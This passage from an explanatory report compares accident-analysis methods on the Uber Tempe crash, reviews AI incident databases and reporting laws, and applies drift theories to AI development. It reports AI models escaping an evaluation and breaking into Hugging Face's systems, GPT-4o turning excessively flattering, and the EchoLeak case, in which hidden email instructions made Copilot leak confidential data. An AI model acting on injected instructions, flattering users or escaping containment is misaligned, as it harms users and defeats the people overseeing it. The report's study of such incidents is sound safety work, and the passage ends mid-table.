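All three accounts include the phone, the software and the company but differ in how they rank them. The NTSB separates one probable cause from several contributing factors, whereas neither AcciMap nor CAST requires the analyst to choose a main cause.

Green finds it highly surprising that the NTSB classed ATG's failings as contributing factors and the operator's inattention as the probable cause. In a later part of his series on the Visual Expert site, he notes that even short periods of monitoring a highly automated vehicle make people less vigilant and slower to respond, and that the NTSB accepted this. His objection has force, because the NTSB wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It is weaker for this particular operator, whose attention did not simply fade, since she was streaming a show for the whole trip.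 According to Green, she was charged while Uber escaped all liability. However, the NTSB's findings are not meant to settle such questions, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

The recommendations in the NTSB report look much more systemic than its statement of probable cause. The NTSB addressed all six to organisations, and the three that mention operators' attention treat it as a risk for companies to manage and regulators to check. It asked NHTSA to require safety reports and evaluate them, and Arizona to require an application before testing and have experts review it. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and ATG to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

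| Change | Official report | AcciMap by Stanton and colleagues | CAST analysis above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a company's safety plan before it tests | Recommended to Arizona and other states | Supports permits and new testing laws | Gives the state information it lacked |
| Put a second person in the car | Welcomed after ATG had done it | Recommended | Restores a check on the operator |
| Detect inattention as it happens | Expected in the plans that regulators review | Not listed | Gives operator and supervisor immediate feedback |
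| Keep an object's history when its label changes | Noted as a change ATG had made | Not listed | Corrects the software's process model |
| Block the apparent path across the central reservation | Noted as a change the city had made | Recommended | Likely only if the analyst includes the city |

The AcciMap covers a wider range of factors, while CAST leads to more specific changes in the car and its supervision. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the AcciMap, because Stanton and colleagues could not have known in detail how the software handled an object's history. An analyst with the final report could have included those details in an AcciMap.

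ATG stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had put two people in each car and installed a camera system that warned operators if they looked away for several seconds and also alerted a supervisor. It had also changed the radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In a simulation by ATG, the revised software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

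Earlier recognition was probably the most important of the software changes. The old software waited a second after recognising the emergency before it began to brake, and it limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming that the brakes responded instantly, removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. ATG later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and with both changes the impact would still have been at about 23 mph.

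### Eight methods, one crash

Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash to find a method for a possible British agency that would investigate road collisions. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, sponsored the work and published its own edition. Besides AcciMap and CAST, the researchers applied fault tree analysis, bow-tie, HFACS, FRAM, a form of EAST-BL that breaks nodes instead of links, and STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting), which places each actor's actions on a timeline.

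The methods produced different kinds of results. The fault tree contained only AND gates because every event in it had already happened. The FRAM model showed 7 of 13 functions varying in ways that affected safety. Under HFACS, the alleged use of the phone was a routine violation, meaning a habit that supervisors tolerate. In the network analysis, 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information and 5 of 19 actors fell short of what was needed.

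The researchers then judged the methods against four sets of criteria.

| Criteria | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage of Rasmussen's six levels | AcciMap and CAST covered all six, EAST-BL five, bow-tie three and the others four |
| Coverage of his seven tenets | AcciMap covered six, most others five, bow-tie four and FRAM three |
| Method, including reliability, validity and ease of auditing | AcciMap and fault tree analysis did best |
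| Practical use, including training, time and simplicity | AcciMap did best |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap together with the Actor Map. This result is less independent than it looks in the table. Rasmussen developed AcciMap, so a test based on his levels and tenets favours it, and Stanton and colleagues admit that its success against the tenets is perhaps no surprise. They also made the practical ratings themselves, based on their expertise and their experience of applying the methods to this crash, so other investigators might find a different method easier. However, Stanton helped to create EAST-BL, so the team did not simply favour its own invention.

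The researchers also cite earlier comparisons as evidence that AcciMap is superior in several fields. One of these, Underwood and Waterson's study of the Grayrigg derailment, mainly concluded that the Swiss cheese model remained viable. The main arguments for using AcciMap on road crashes are therefore its wide coverage and the researchers' judgment that it is easy to use.

No method covered all seven tenets. AcciMap did not capture the gradual migration from safe to unsafe practice, because it does not show change over time. For the Tempe crash, an analyst could put the removal of the second operator, the disabled Volvo braking and the neglected recordings in separate boxes, but the diagram would not show in what order these arose or whether each made the next easier to accept. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding causal loop diagrams, which trace how changes reinforce or restrain one another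 over time.

AcciMap also has no built-in list of factors, so what appears in the diagram depends on the analyst. Stanton and colleagues found little evidence on the reliability and validity of most of the eight methods and called for studies. In one such study, 30 analysts later worked on this same crash.

### Factors in other automated-vehicle crashes

The Tempe crash provides little evidence about how well today's automated cars detect pedestrians, because the software was an unfinished version from early 2018 and ATG replaced important parts of it later that year. The organisational factors behind the crash are more likely to remain relevant.

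Inattention among people supervising automation was already a known problem. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Both involved driver-assistance systems that could steer and respond to slowing traffic but needed constant supervision. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether a driver was engaged and to warn one who wasn't. ATG was not one of the six, but its cars also depended on an attentive operator, and at the time it was moving to a single operator with a camera that gave no warnings.

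A later example from Cruise suggests that another factor, ATG's failure to plan for people crossing outside crosswalks, can recur in other forms. According to Missy Cummings, Cruise expanded to San Francisco when its cars had not had enough training on articulated buses. Both companies put cars on the road without adequately preparing them for road users that anyone familiar with the streets would have expected. Cummings's brief account doesn't show which decisions by managers or regulators led to the gap in training at Cruise.

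An AcciMap of a driverless car's crashes would still need a driving level, even with no operator at the wheel who could be distracted. The analyst would have to find out who, if anyone, watches the car remotely, how many cars that person watches at once, and whether an alert leaves them enough time to act.

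## What reports of AI incidents let analysts conclude

The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to decisions inside ATG because it had the car's data, the operator's phone records and ATG's figures on staff who broke the rules. Analysts of other AI incidents often have only what journalists found or what the people involved chose to publish.

Suppose a newspaper reports the death in the imagined hospital, where a patient with a torn aorta waited while the radiologist read head scans flagged by an AI tool. The article gives the date, names the vendor and quotes the family. An analyst would need much more information than that to draw an AcciMap or use CAST.

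| Evidence | What the analyst could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | When the chest scan arrived, and which scans the radiologist opened first |
| The AI's settings and instructions | Whether the vendor had recently made the tool flag more scans |
| Staffing records | Whether a second radiologist should have been on duty |
| Procurement records | Whether the hospital asked how flagged scans would delay the others |
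| Earlier warnings | Whether staff had complained about late chest scans, and who read the complaints |

The analyst can conclude from the article alone that the hospital used the tool and that the patient waited, but not whether a different flag rate, reading order or night shift would have prevented the death.

### What the public databases hold

Public databases of AI incidents include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both draw on news articles, and the OECD collects and classifies its articles automatically. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that these databases lack activity logs and details of the AI system and the tools it used.

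*Incident 1604*, an example of a record in the AI Incident Database, covers the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The record has a short description, six notes on the chronology, and links to eight press articles, three company posts and one outside reconstruction. OpenAI (2026) published its own account, and outside researchers published assessments.

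Incident databases can show that a type of incident happens and in which sectors people report it. They provide much weaker evidence about causes. One classification based on public information listed "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. With internal records, an investigator might have found that the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers led to biased feedback. Ezell and colleagues also cite two crashes of the same automated vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A broad classification could assign both crashes the same harm and technical cause, although they probably need different repairs.

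### A framework for incidents with AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and payment accounts. The framework sorts causes into three types and lists the information an investigator needs to test for each.

| Type of factor | What it covers | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to users and tools) | The standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation and a log of changes |
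| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The user's request, web pages and other material the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning, responses and actions can also help with the other two types, as can timestamps and the exact system version. A change log is useful because a developer may not know which change caused a problem. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together.

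The term "cognitive errors" describes flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website could overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose a riskier way to collect card details, or leave out error handling. These are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, respectively. The agent's written reasoning may show which kind of failure occurred, so it is the closest thing to a process model that an analyst can read. However, it does not always reflect how the agent reached its answer.

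Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

- The system factor was scaffolding that detected neither the malicious instructions nor the harmful output.
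- The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read.
- The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and obeyed anyway.

An investigator would need the logs and Copilot's reasoning to decide between those two explanations. They would also need documentation of the defences and Microsoft's changes to them to judge whether the repair was adequate. The case therefore shows that investigators can use the framework to ask precise questions, but it does not show that they would find the right answers.

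The framework barely covers organisations, unlike HFACS, which covers them but has no category for an AI's mistake. The framework's detailed list of causes includes the AI, its task and its surroundings, but not staffing, procurement or ignored warnings. An investigator could use it to establish that Copilot's filter was weak, but would need a method like CAST to examine why Microsoft considered the filter good enough.

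Even the records that the framework does ask for may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing unless the law required it. If the imagined benefits office used an agent to summarise claims, and a claimant won an appeal five months after losing a payment, a 30-day log of the summary would have been deleted four months earlier. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, which would be sensible for benefits decisions. Because full logs contain private information, they want incident reports to include redacted versions and developers to keep the complete ones for investigators.

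### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Analysts can also look for patterns across many reports that each give little detail. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which an AI system harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, or 86%, so the results depend heavily on one automated search of the news.

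The researchers gave each incident one code for harm to the child, one for harm to society, and one for the primary failure, meaning the failure closest to the harm. In 112 cases, the reports did not support a code for harm to the child. After a pilot, two researchers coded each remaining incident independently and then settled their disagreements.

Problems with how people deployed, governed or relied on the AI were the primary failure in 779 incidents (59%). Misuse accounted for 297 (22%), faults in the model for 196 (15%) and poor handling of data for 59 (4%). The most common type was "violation of contextual norms", with 398 incidents. For example, Snap put a chatbot in an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

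Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children overwhelmingly involves people and organisations as well as technology. They may be right, but an analysis of press reports would tend to produce this result even if they were wrong. A journalist can see that a chatbot is talking to 13-year-olds but usually can't see its training data, so a researcher working from the article has more reason to record a deployment failure than a fault in the model. Hulme and colleagues suspected a similar effect in accident studies.

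The table compares the main combinations of harm and failure with how common each failure was across the whole collection. The percentages come from the study's counts.

| Harm | Primary failure | Incidents with both | Share of incidents with this harm | Share of all 1,331 incidents with this failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity (475) | Violation of contextual norms | 147 | 31% | 30% |
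| Psychological (409) | Violation of contextual norms | 117 | 29% | 30% |
| Psychological (409) | Overreliance or misleadingly human-like design | 49 | 12% | 11% |
| Sexualisation or sexual exploitation (447) | Violation of contextual norms | 138 | 31% | 30% |
| Sexualisation or sexual exploitation (447) | Malicious use | 100 | 22% | 17% |
| Sexualisation or sexual exploitation (447) | Failure to comply with rules or good governance | 78 | 17% | 17% |
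| Physical harm to the public (298) | Violation of contextual norms | 85 | 29% | 30% |

Malicious use was clearly more common in the sexual cases than in the collection as a whole. The other failures accompanied each harm about as often as they appeared overall. Violation of contextual norms is the most common failure in several rows mainly because it is the most common failure overall. These figures therefore give little support for matching particular remedies to particular harms, except perhaps stronger controls on deliberate misuse of image tools.

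Jiao and colleagues claim that failures and harms are associated, not that the failures caused the harms. They define a "harm-to-failure pathway" as a harm code and a failure code appearing in the same incident, and they ran no statistical tests. The reports vary in detail, and the press is more likely to cover sudden and shocking events than harms that build up privately, such as dependence on a chatbot. One product can also generate many related reports. The collection has no comparison group of children who used similar systems without harm, so analysts can't tell from it how much any failure raises the risk.

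Recording only one failure per incident also omits the interactions that a systemic analysis would examine. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues write that the model's error was ordinary and that the response procedure made it severe, but they count the incident only as a reliability failure.

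The researchers measured how well their coders agreed on 150 incidents, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. By convention, firm conclusions need a score above 0.80, so the researchers treat every finding about failures as provisional. The coders had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from poor governance, and improper use from malicious use. The two types in each pair belong to the same broad group, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts for single types.

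### Reporting systems modelled on aviation and medicine

A reporting system could collect evidence that journalists cannot get. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
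- whether to cover safety, security or people's rights
- whether to include near misses and hazards as well as actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether reporters can remain anonymous
- what the recipient does with the reports

The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. People report their own mistakes more readily when nobody will punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold a company accountable may need to impose penalties. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable.

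The main example of a system for learning from incident reports comes from aviation. Pilots and other staff send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for AI might let the radiologist in the imagined hospital report, before a patient died, that flagged head scans were delaying urgent chest scans.

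Evidence from medicine supports including near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A rule covering only major harm would have missed more than 99% of those reports. Medicine also offers an argument for compulsory reporting, since manufacturers acting under legal duties submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Wei and Heim think compulsory reports of severe harm could work alongside voluntary reports of near misses. A company could notify the authorities quickly and add its findings later.

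Any compulsory reporting system needs to define carefully what must be reported. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report thefts in which the thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

The aviation model may not transfer well to AI. When American railways tried a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI developers' staff have almost no unions. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries at once. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits, so their study is more useful for designing a system than for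 deciding whether to have one.

### What the law required in 2026

When Wei and Heim finished their survey of laws in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

California passed its own law later that year. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review lists what counts as critical:

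- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- loss of control that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The list does not include logs, staffing records, earlier warnings or an analysis of causes. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year. This may reveal trends, but it will not give an outside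 analyst enough detail to draw an AcciMap.

The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explains that the EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One, under Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked signatories for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. This is much closer to what a safety analyst needs, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on.

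Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker says this duty starts in August 2026, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on severity. But in July 2026 the EU postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check whether the delay covers incident reports before relying on the original date.

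A wrongly stopped payment in the imagined benefits office would not meet California's definition of a critical incident. It might meet the EU's, which covers violations of rights as well as physical harm. But the duty to report would fall on the software company, which won't know it has anything to report because it doesn't receive the appeal rulings.

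## Organisational drift and normal accidents

An incident report usually describes one event, such as a wrongly stopped payment, but the conditions behind it may have developed over years. Three especially influential accounts address how organisations come to have serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the structure of some technologies, Rasmussen blamed the pressures of cost and workload, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to treat warning signs as normal.

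### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the control room's instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood the reactor's condition and acted accordingly. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as saying that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

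Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to what he called normal accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or immediately understand. Perrow called the opposite "linear". Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. In a system with both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. By "normal", Perrow meant that accidents are inevitable in such a system, not that they are frequent.

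Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. His standard for catastrophe, as quoted in Ohio University's *Book Review*, includes the ability to kill hundreds of people "in one blow". Most workplaces that use AI have far less potential for harm, but his two dimensions can still describe them.

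### Two workplaces on Perrow's dimensions

The placements below are illustrations based on the invented pharmacy, where a pharmacist approves doses that an AI proposes, and the invented software company, where an AI agent writes most of the code.

| Workplace | Complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Mostly linear: the AI proposes, the pharmacist approves and the nurse gives the drug, and one patient's dose doesn't affect another's | Fairly loose: an hour or more usually passes before the nurse gives the drug, and the nurse can query it |
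| Software company | Complex: 80 changes go live together at 5 p.m., and any two of them might interact | Tight: all 100,000 customers get the new version at once |

Eighty changes form 80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160 pairs, but the reviewer examines changes one at a time. The pharmacy's position in the table is less certain than it looks, because an emergency injection leaves no spare hour and a vendor update to the AI could make every patient's dose wrong for the same reason on the same day.

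Now suppose the software company releases each day's changes to 1% of its customers and waits an hour before releasing them to the rest. If staff need 30 minutes to notice a fault and reverse it, the fault reaches 1,000 customers instead of 100,000. The delay loosens the coupling but does not reduce the complexity, since there are still 3,160 pairs of changes. Complexity may even rise slightly, because two versions of the software run side by side for an hour. To reduce it, the company would have to release fewer changes together, since 40 changes form only 780 pairs.

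The delay must be longer than the time people need to respond. If it were ten minutes, the fault would reach every customer before anyone had dealt with it. *Normal Accidents*, an Encyclopedia.com entry on Perrow's theory, likewise explains that interacting failures do not cause a normal accident when people have enough time to solve the problem. Waiting must also be safe. In Tempe, Uber's software withheld braking for one second while the car kept moving towards Elaine Herzberg.

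### Rasmussen's boundary of safe operation

Perrow's two dimensions describe a system at one moment, whereas Rasmussen described how working practice changes over time. He pictured practice as a point moving inside three boundaries. These mark where the organisation runs out of money, where staff have more work than they will accept, and where the work is no longer safe. Managers push practice away from financial failure and staff push it away from overwork, and both tend to move it towards the boundary of safe operation.

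People notice an overspent budget or an exhausting shift almost at once, but they may not know they have crossed the safety boundary until somebody gets hurt. The hospital cuts a post in the pharmacy to save money, and the remaining pharmacists stop opening patients' records so they can finish the queue. Each step solves a real problem, and on most days nothing goes wrong.

The people taking these steps may not know about one another. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel, without realising how those decisions could interact. The paper adds that in a system that has migrated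 this far, another event would have triggered the loss if the actual one had not.

### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers had found erosion on the O-rings after earlier flights and recorded it openly, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The evening before the launch, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer argued that it was too cold to fly. In earlier years, NASA would have had to establish that the launch was safe, but by then people who wanted to delay had to prove that it was unsafe.

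Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because it has repeatedly caused no disaster. In her account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and their organisation had given them reasons to believe it.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's final launch. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

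Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts explain different parts of the drift in the pharmacy. The pharmacists began to skip the patient's record because of their workload, and the shift manager no longer regards this as a problem because months have passed without a known injury.

### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some hazardous organisations had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory led them to expect. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Paul Schulman set out to learn why. They studied US air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two aircraft carriers, and later added a nuclear plant. On the carriers, three senior researchers made repeated trips of five to ten days over three years, watching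 the crew and learning their jobs.

Researchers found several practices that seemed to keep high-reliability organisations safe. On aircraft carriers, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, so one can catch another's mistake. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. *Organizing for Reliability* also describes different arrangements of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods. Later researchers added habits of mind, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

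The software company could give every developer the sailor's power to stop, letting them halt the 5 p.m. release without asking a manager. This would work well on most days, because yesterday's software is usually safe to run for another night, but it could delay an urgent security repair. Leveson and colleagues make the same point about carriers, where a sailor can only make the situation safer, and usually acts when the skies are nearly empty. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

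### Leveson and colleagues' objection to both schools

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's classification of industries doesn't match the accident record. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the least dangerous group, although manufacturing includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have high accident rates. They think he was wrong to classify whole industries, because engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make each design. Spacecraft designers, for example, prefer loose coupling.

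Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's coupling and complexity from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, the theory is circular, because he classified the systems using the accidents it is supposed to explain.

The comparison of accident rates is not decisive, however. Perrow claimed that these systems will have some accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which is compatible with a low total. But this defence makes the theory very hard to test because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, the absence of normal accidents so far never rules out a future one. Few actual accidents support the theory either. Bourrier notes that Perrow did not class the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents, and that Andrew Hopkins concluded that even Three Mile Island was not one.

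Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the high-reliability researchers for choosing organisations with good safety records and then crediting the organisations' practices for those records. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This supports Perrow's theory more than it refutes it. The organisations also had nearly complete knowledge of their technology and changed it slowly. The aircraft carriers operated in peacetime, when they could cancel flights in bad weather. A company that replaces its AI model every few months lacks that knowledge and stability, so it can't assume that the same practices would protect it.

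Roberts's test for a high-reliability organisation is also loose. An organisation passes if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a dangerous activity could fail at almost any second, so an organisation with accidents every day might still pass.

Bourrier's history contains a partial answer to these criticisms, though she wasn't responding to them directly. The Berkeley group deliberately selected organisations from which society demanded failure-free operation, and never meant to test a representative sample. Rochlin worried that the name "high-reliability organisation" suggested a fixed standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. These points are a good reply to anyone who thinks the group offered a recipe for every company, but they don't show that the organisations' practices made them safe.

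La Porte said in 1994 that his group's work followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it. Perrow was less conciliatory and suspected that the researchers had become too close to the people they studied. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to Perrow by researchers who had tried to combine the two theories, reports that he still thought normal accidents were inevitable whatever practices an organisation followed. He also held that complexity and coupling do not depend on when a system is operating. This second claim is hard to accept for the software company, where the number of pairs of changes quadrupled between a quiet month and a busy one.

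Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove hazards through design, for example by replacing a hazardous material or separating parts that don't need to interact. They also prefer to model how pressure weakens an organisation's controls over time. In a simulation of NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development greatly reduced safety and improved the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone. The managers found this surprising and persuasive, but the result came from a model rather than from an organisation that had tried both schedules.

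### Two papers from 2026 on AI

Barkett and colleagues' September 2026 paper applies normalisation of deviance to the companies developing the most advanced AI. It draws on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave it faulty data. Boeing had designed the software as a minor system for rare situations and then expanded its authority, judging each change acceptable.

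The paper identifies four mechanisms behind these disasters and looks for each in AI development. The last column below gives the main gap in the evidence.

| Mechanism | Past example | Evidence from AI | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China | Whether competition changed a particular safety decision |
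| False assurance from success | Safe flights made O-ring erosion look acceptable | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as signs of safety | Whether anyone lowered a standard for this reason |
| Structural secrecy (the division of work stops warnings reaching decision-makers) | Three Mile Island's operators handled faults informally and did not report them | Safety researchers have resigned, some saying publicly that products came first | How often warnings failed to reach the people deciding |
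| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was meant to oversee | Developers write and apply their own safety policies | Whether oversight has weakened or never existed |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. Aviation had an established regulator that came to rely on the manufacturer, while AI developers have set most of their own rules from the start. The lack of independent checks is dangerous in both cases, but only the aviation case is clearly an example of drift.

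Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but to show normalisation of deviance, an investigator would also need evidence that staff had seen smaller escapes and come to accept them.

The paper acknowledges that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. It also concedes that AI companies know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Its three disasters were selected because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so they show how drift works but not how often it ends in an accident. The high-reliability researchers, by contrast, chose only successes. Neither the paper nor the high-reliability research compares organisations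 that faced the same pressures and had different results.

Perrow explained Three Mile Island by complexity and coupling. Barkett and colleagues emphasise the improvised fixes that had become routine at the plant, and they call the two explanations complementary. They may be right, but an accident that fits both theories isn't evidence for one over the other.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) uses a wider range of disasters to support six lessons. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) The lessons are to avoid underestimating risk, rewarding the wrong things, constant rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators. The paper's example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the risk department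 responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

The paper is most convincing where the AI case itself is documented. One program chose patients for extra care by using their past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Elsewhere the comparison is only an analogy. For example, one table pairs the 737 MAX with AI companies whose safety reviewers can't veto a release, but it gives no example of such a company or of a decision that a veto would have changed.

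The lesson drawn from a past accident also depends on its details. Kroll and colleagues use the Tempe crash as an example of complacency in people who supervise machines, but they do not mention that the operator was streaming a television show.

The two papers differ on how unusual AI is. Barkett and colleagues think drift is harder to notice in AI because an engineer can measure an eroded O-ring but often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour matters. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are not so new that safety science has to start again. Both groups say safety staff need enough independence to affect decisions. Kroll and colleagues add that an official critic without information, protection or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

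### Detecting drift before an accident

Barkett and colleagues propose using public documents to test whether AI companies are drifting or learning. A researcher would collect successive versions of the companies' safety policies, record whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the revision dates with the dates of competitors' releases and new safety findings. Rules should loosen after competitors' releases if companies are drifting, while revisions should follow safety findings if they are learning. A single revision would prove little, since a competitor's release and a new finding can fall in the same month.

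One obvious measure within an organisation is the number of exceptions to its rules. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a problem that NASA had not fully resolved, and just over 4,000 components whose failure could cause its loss. The number of waivers shows how much risk NASA had accepted, but to detect drift, an analyst would also need to know whether that number was growing, how old the waivers were, and whether anyone still had to justify them. The coding-agent study recommended similar counts for permission exceptions.

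Even a rise in rule-breaking is ambiguous, because people also break rules that no longer serve a purpose. The pharmacy could tell the difference by regularly planting 50 known errors in the queue. The table shows two possible years for the pharmacy.

| | January | December, if practice has drifted | December, if the work has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
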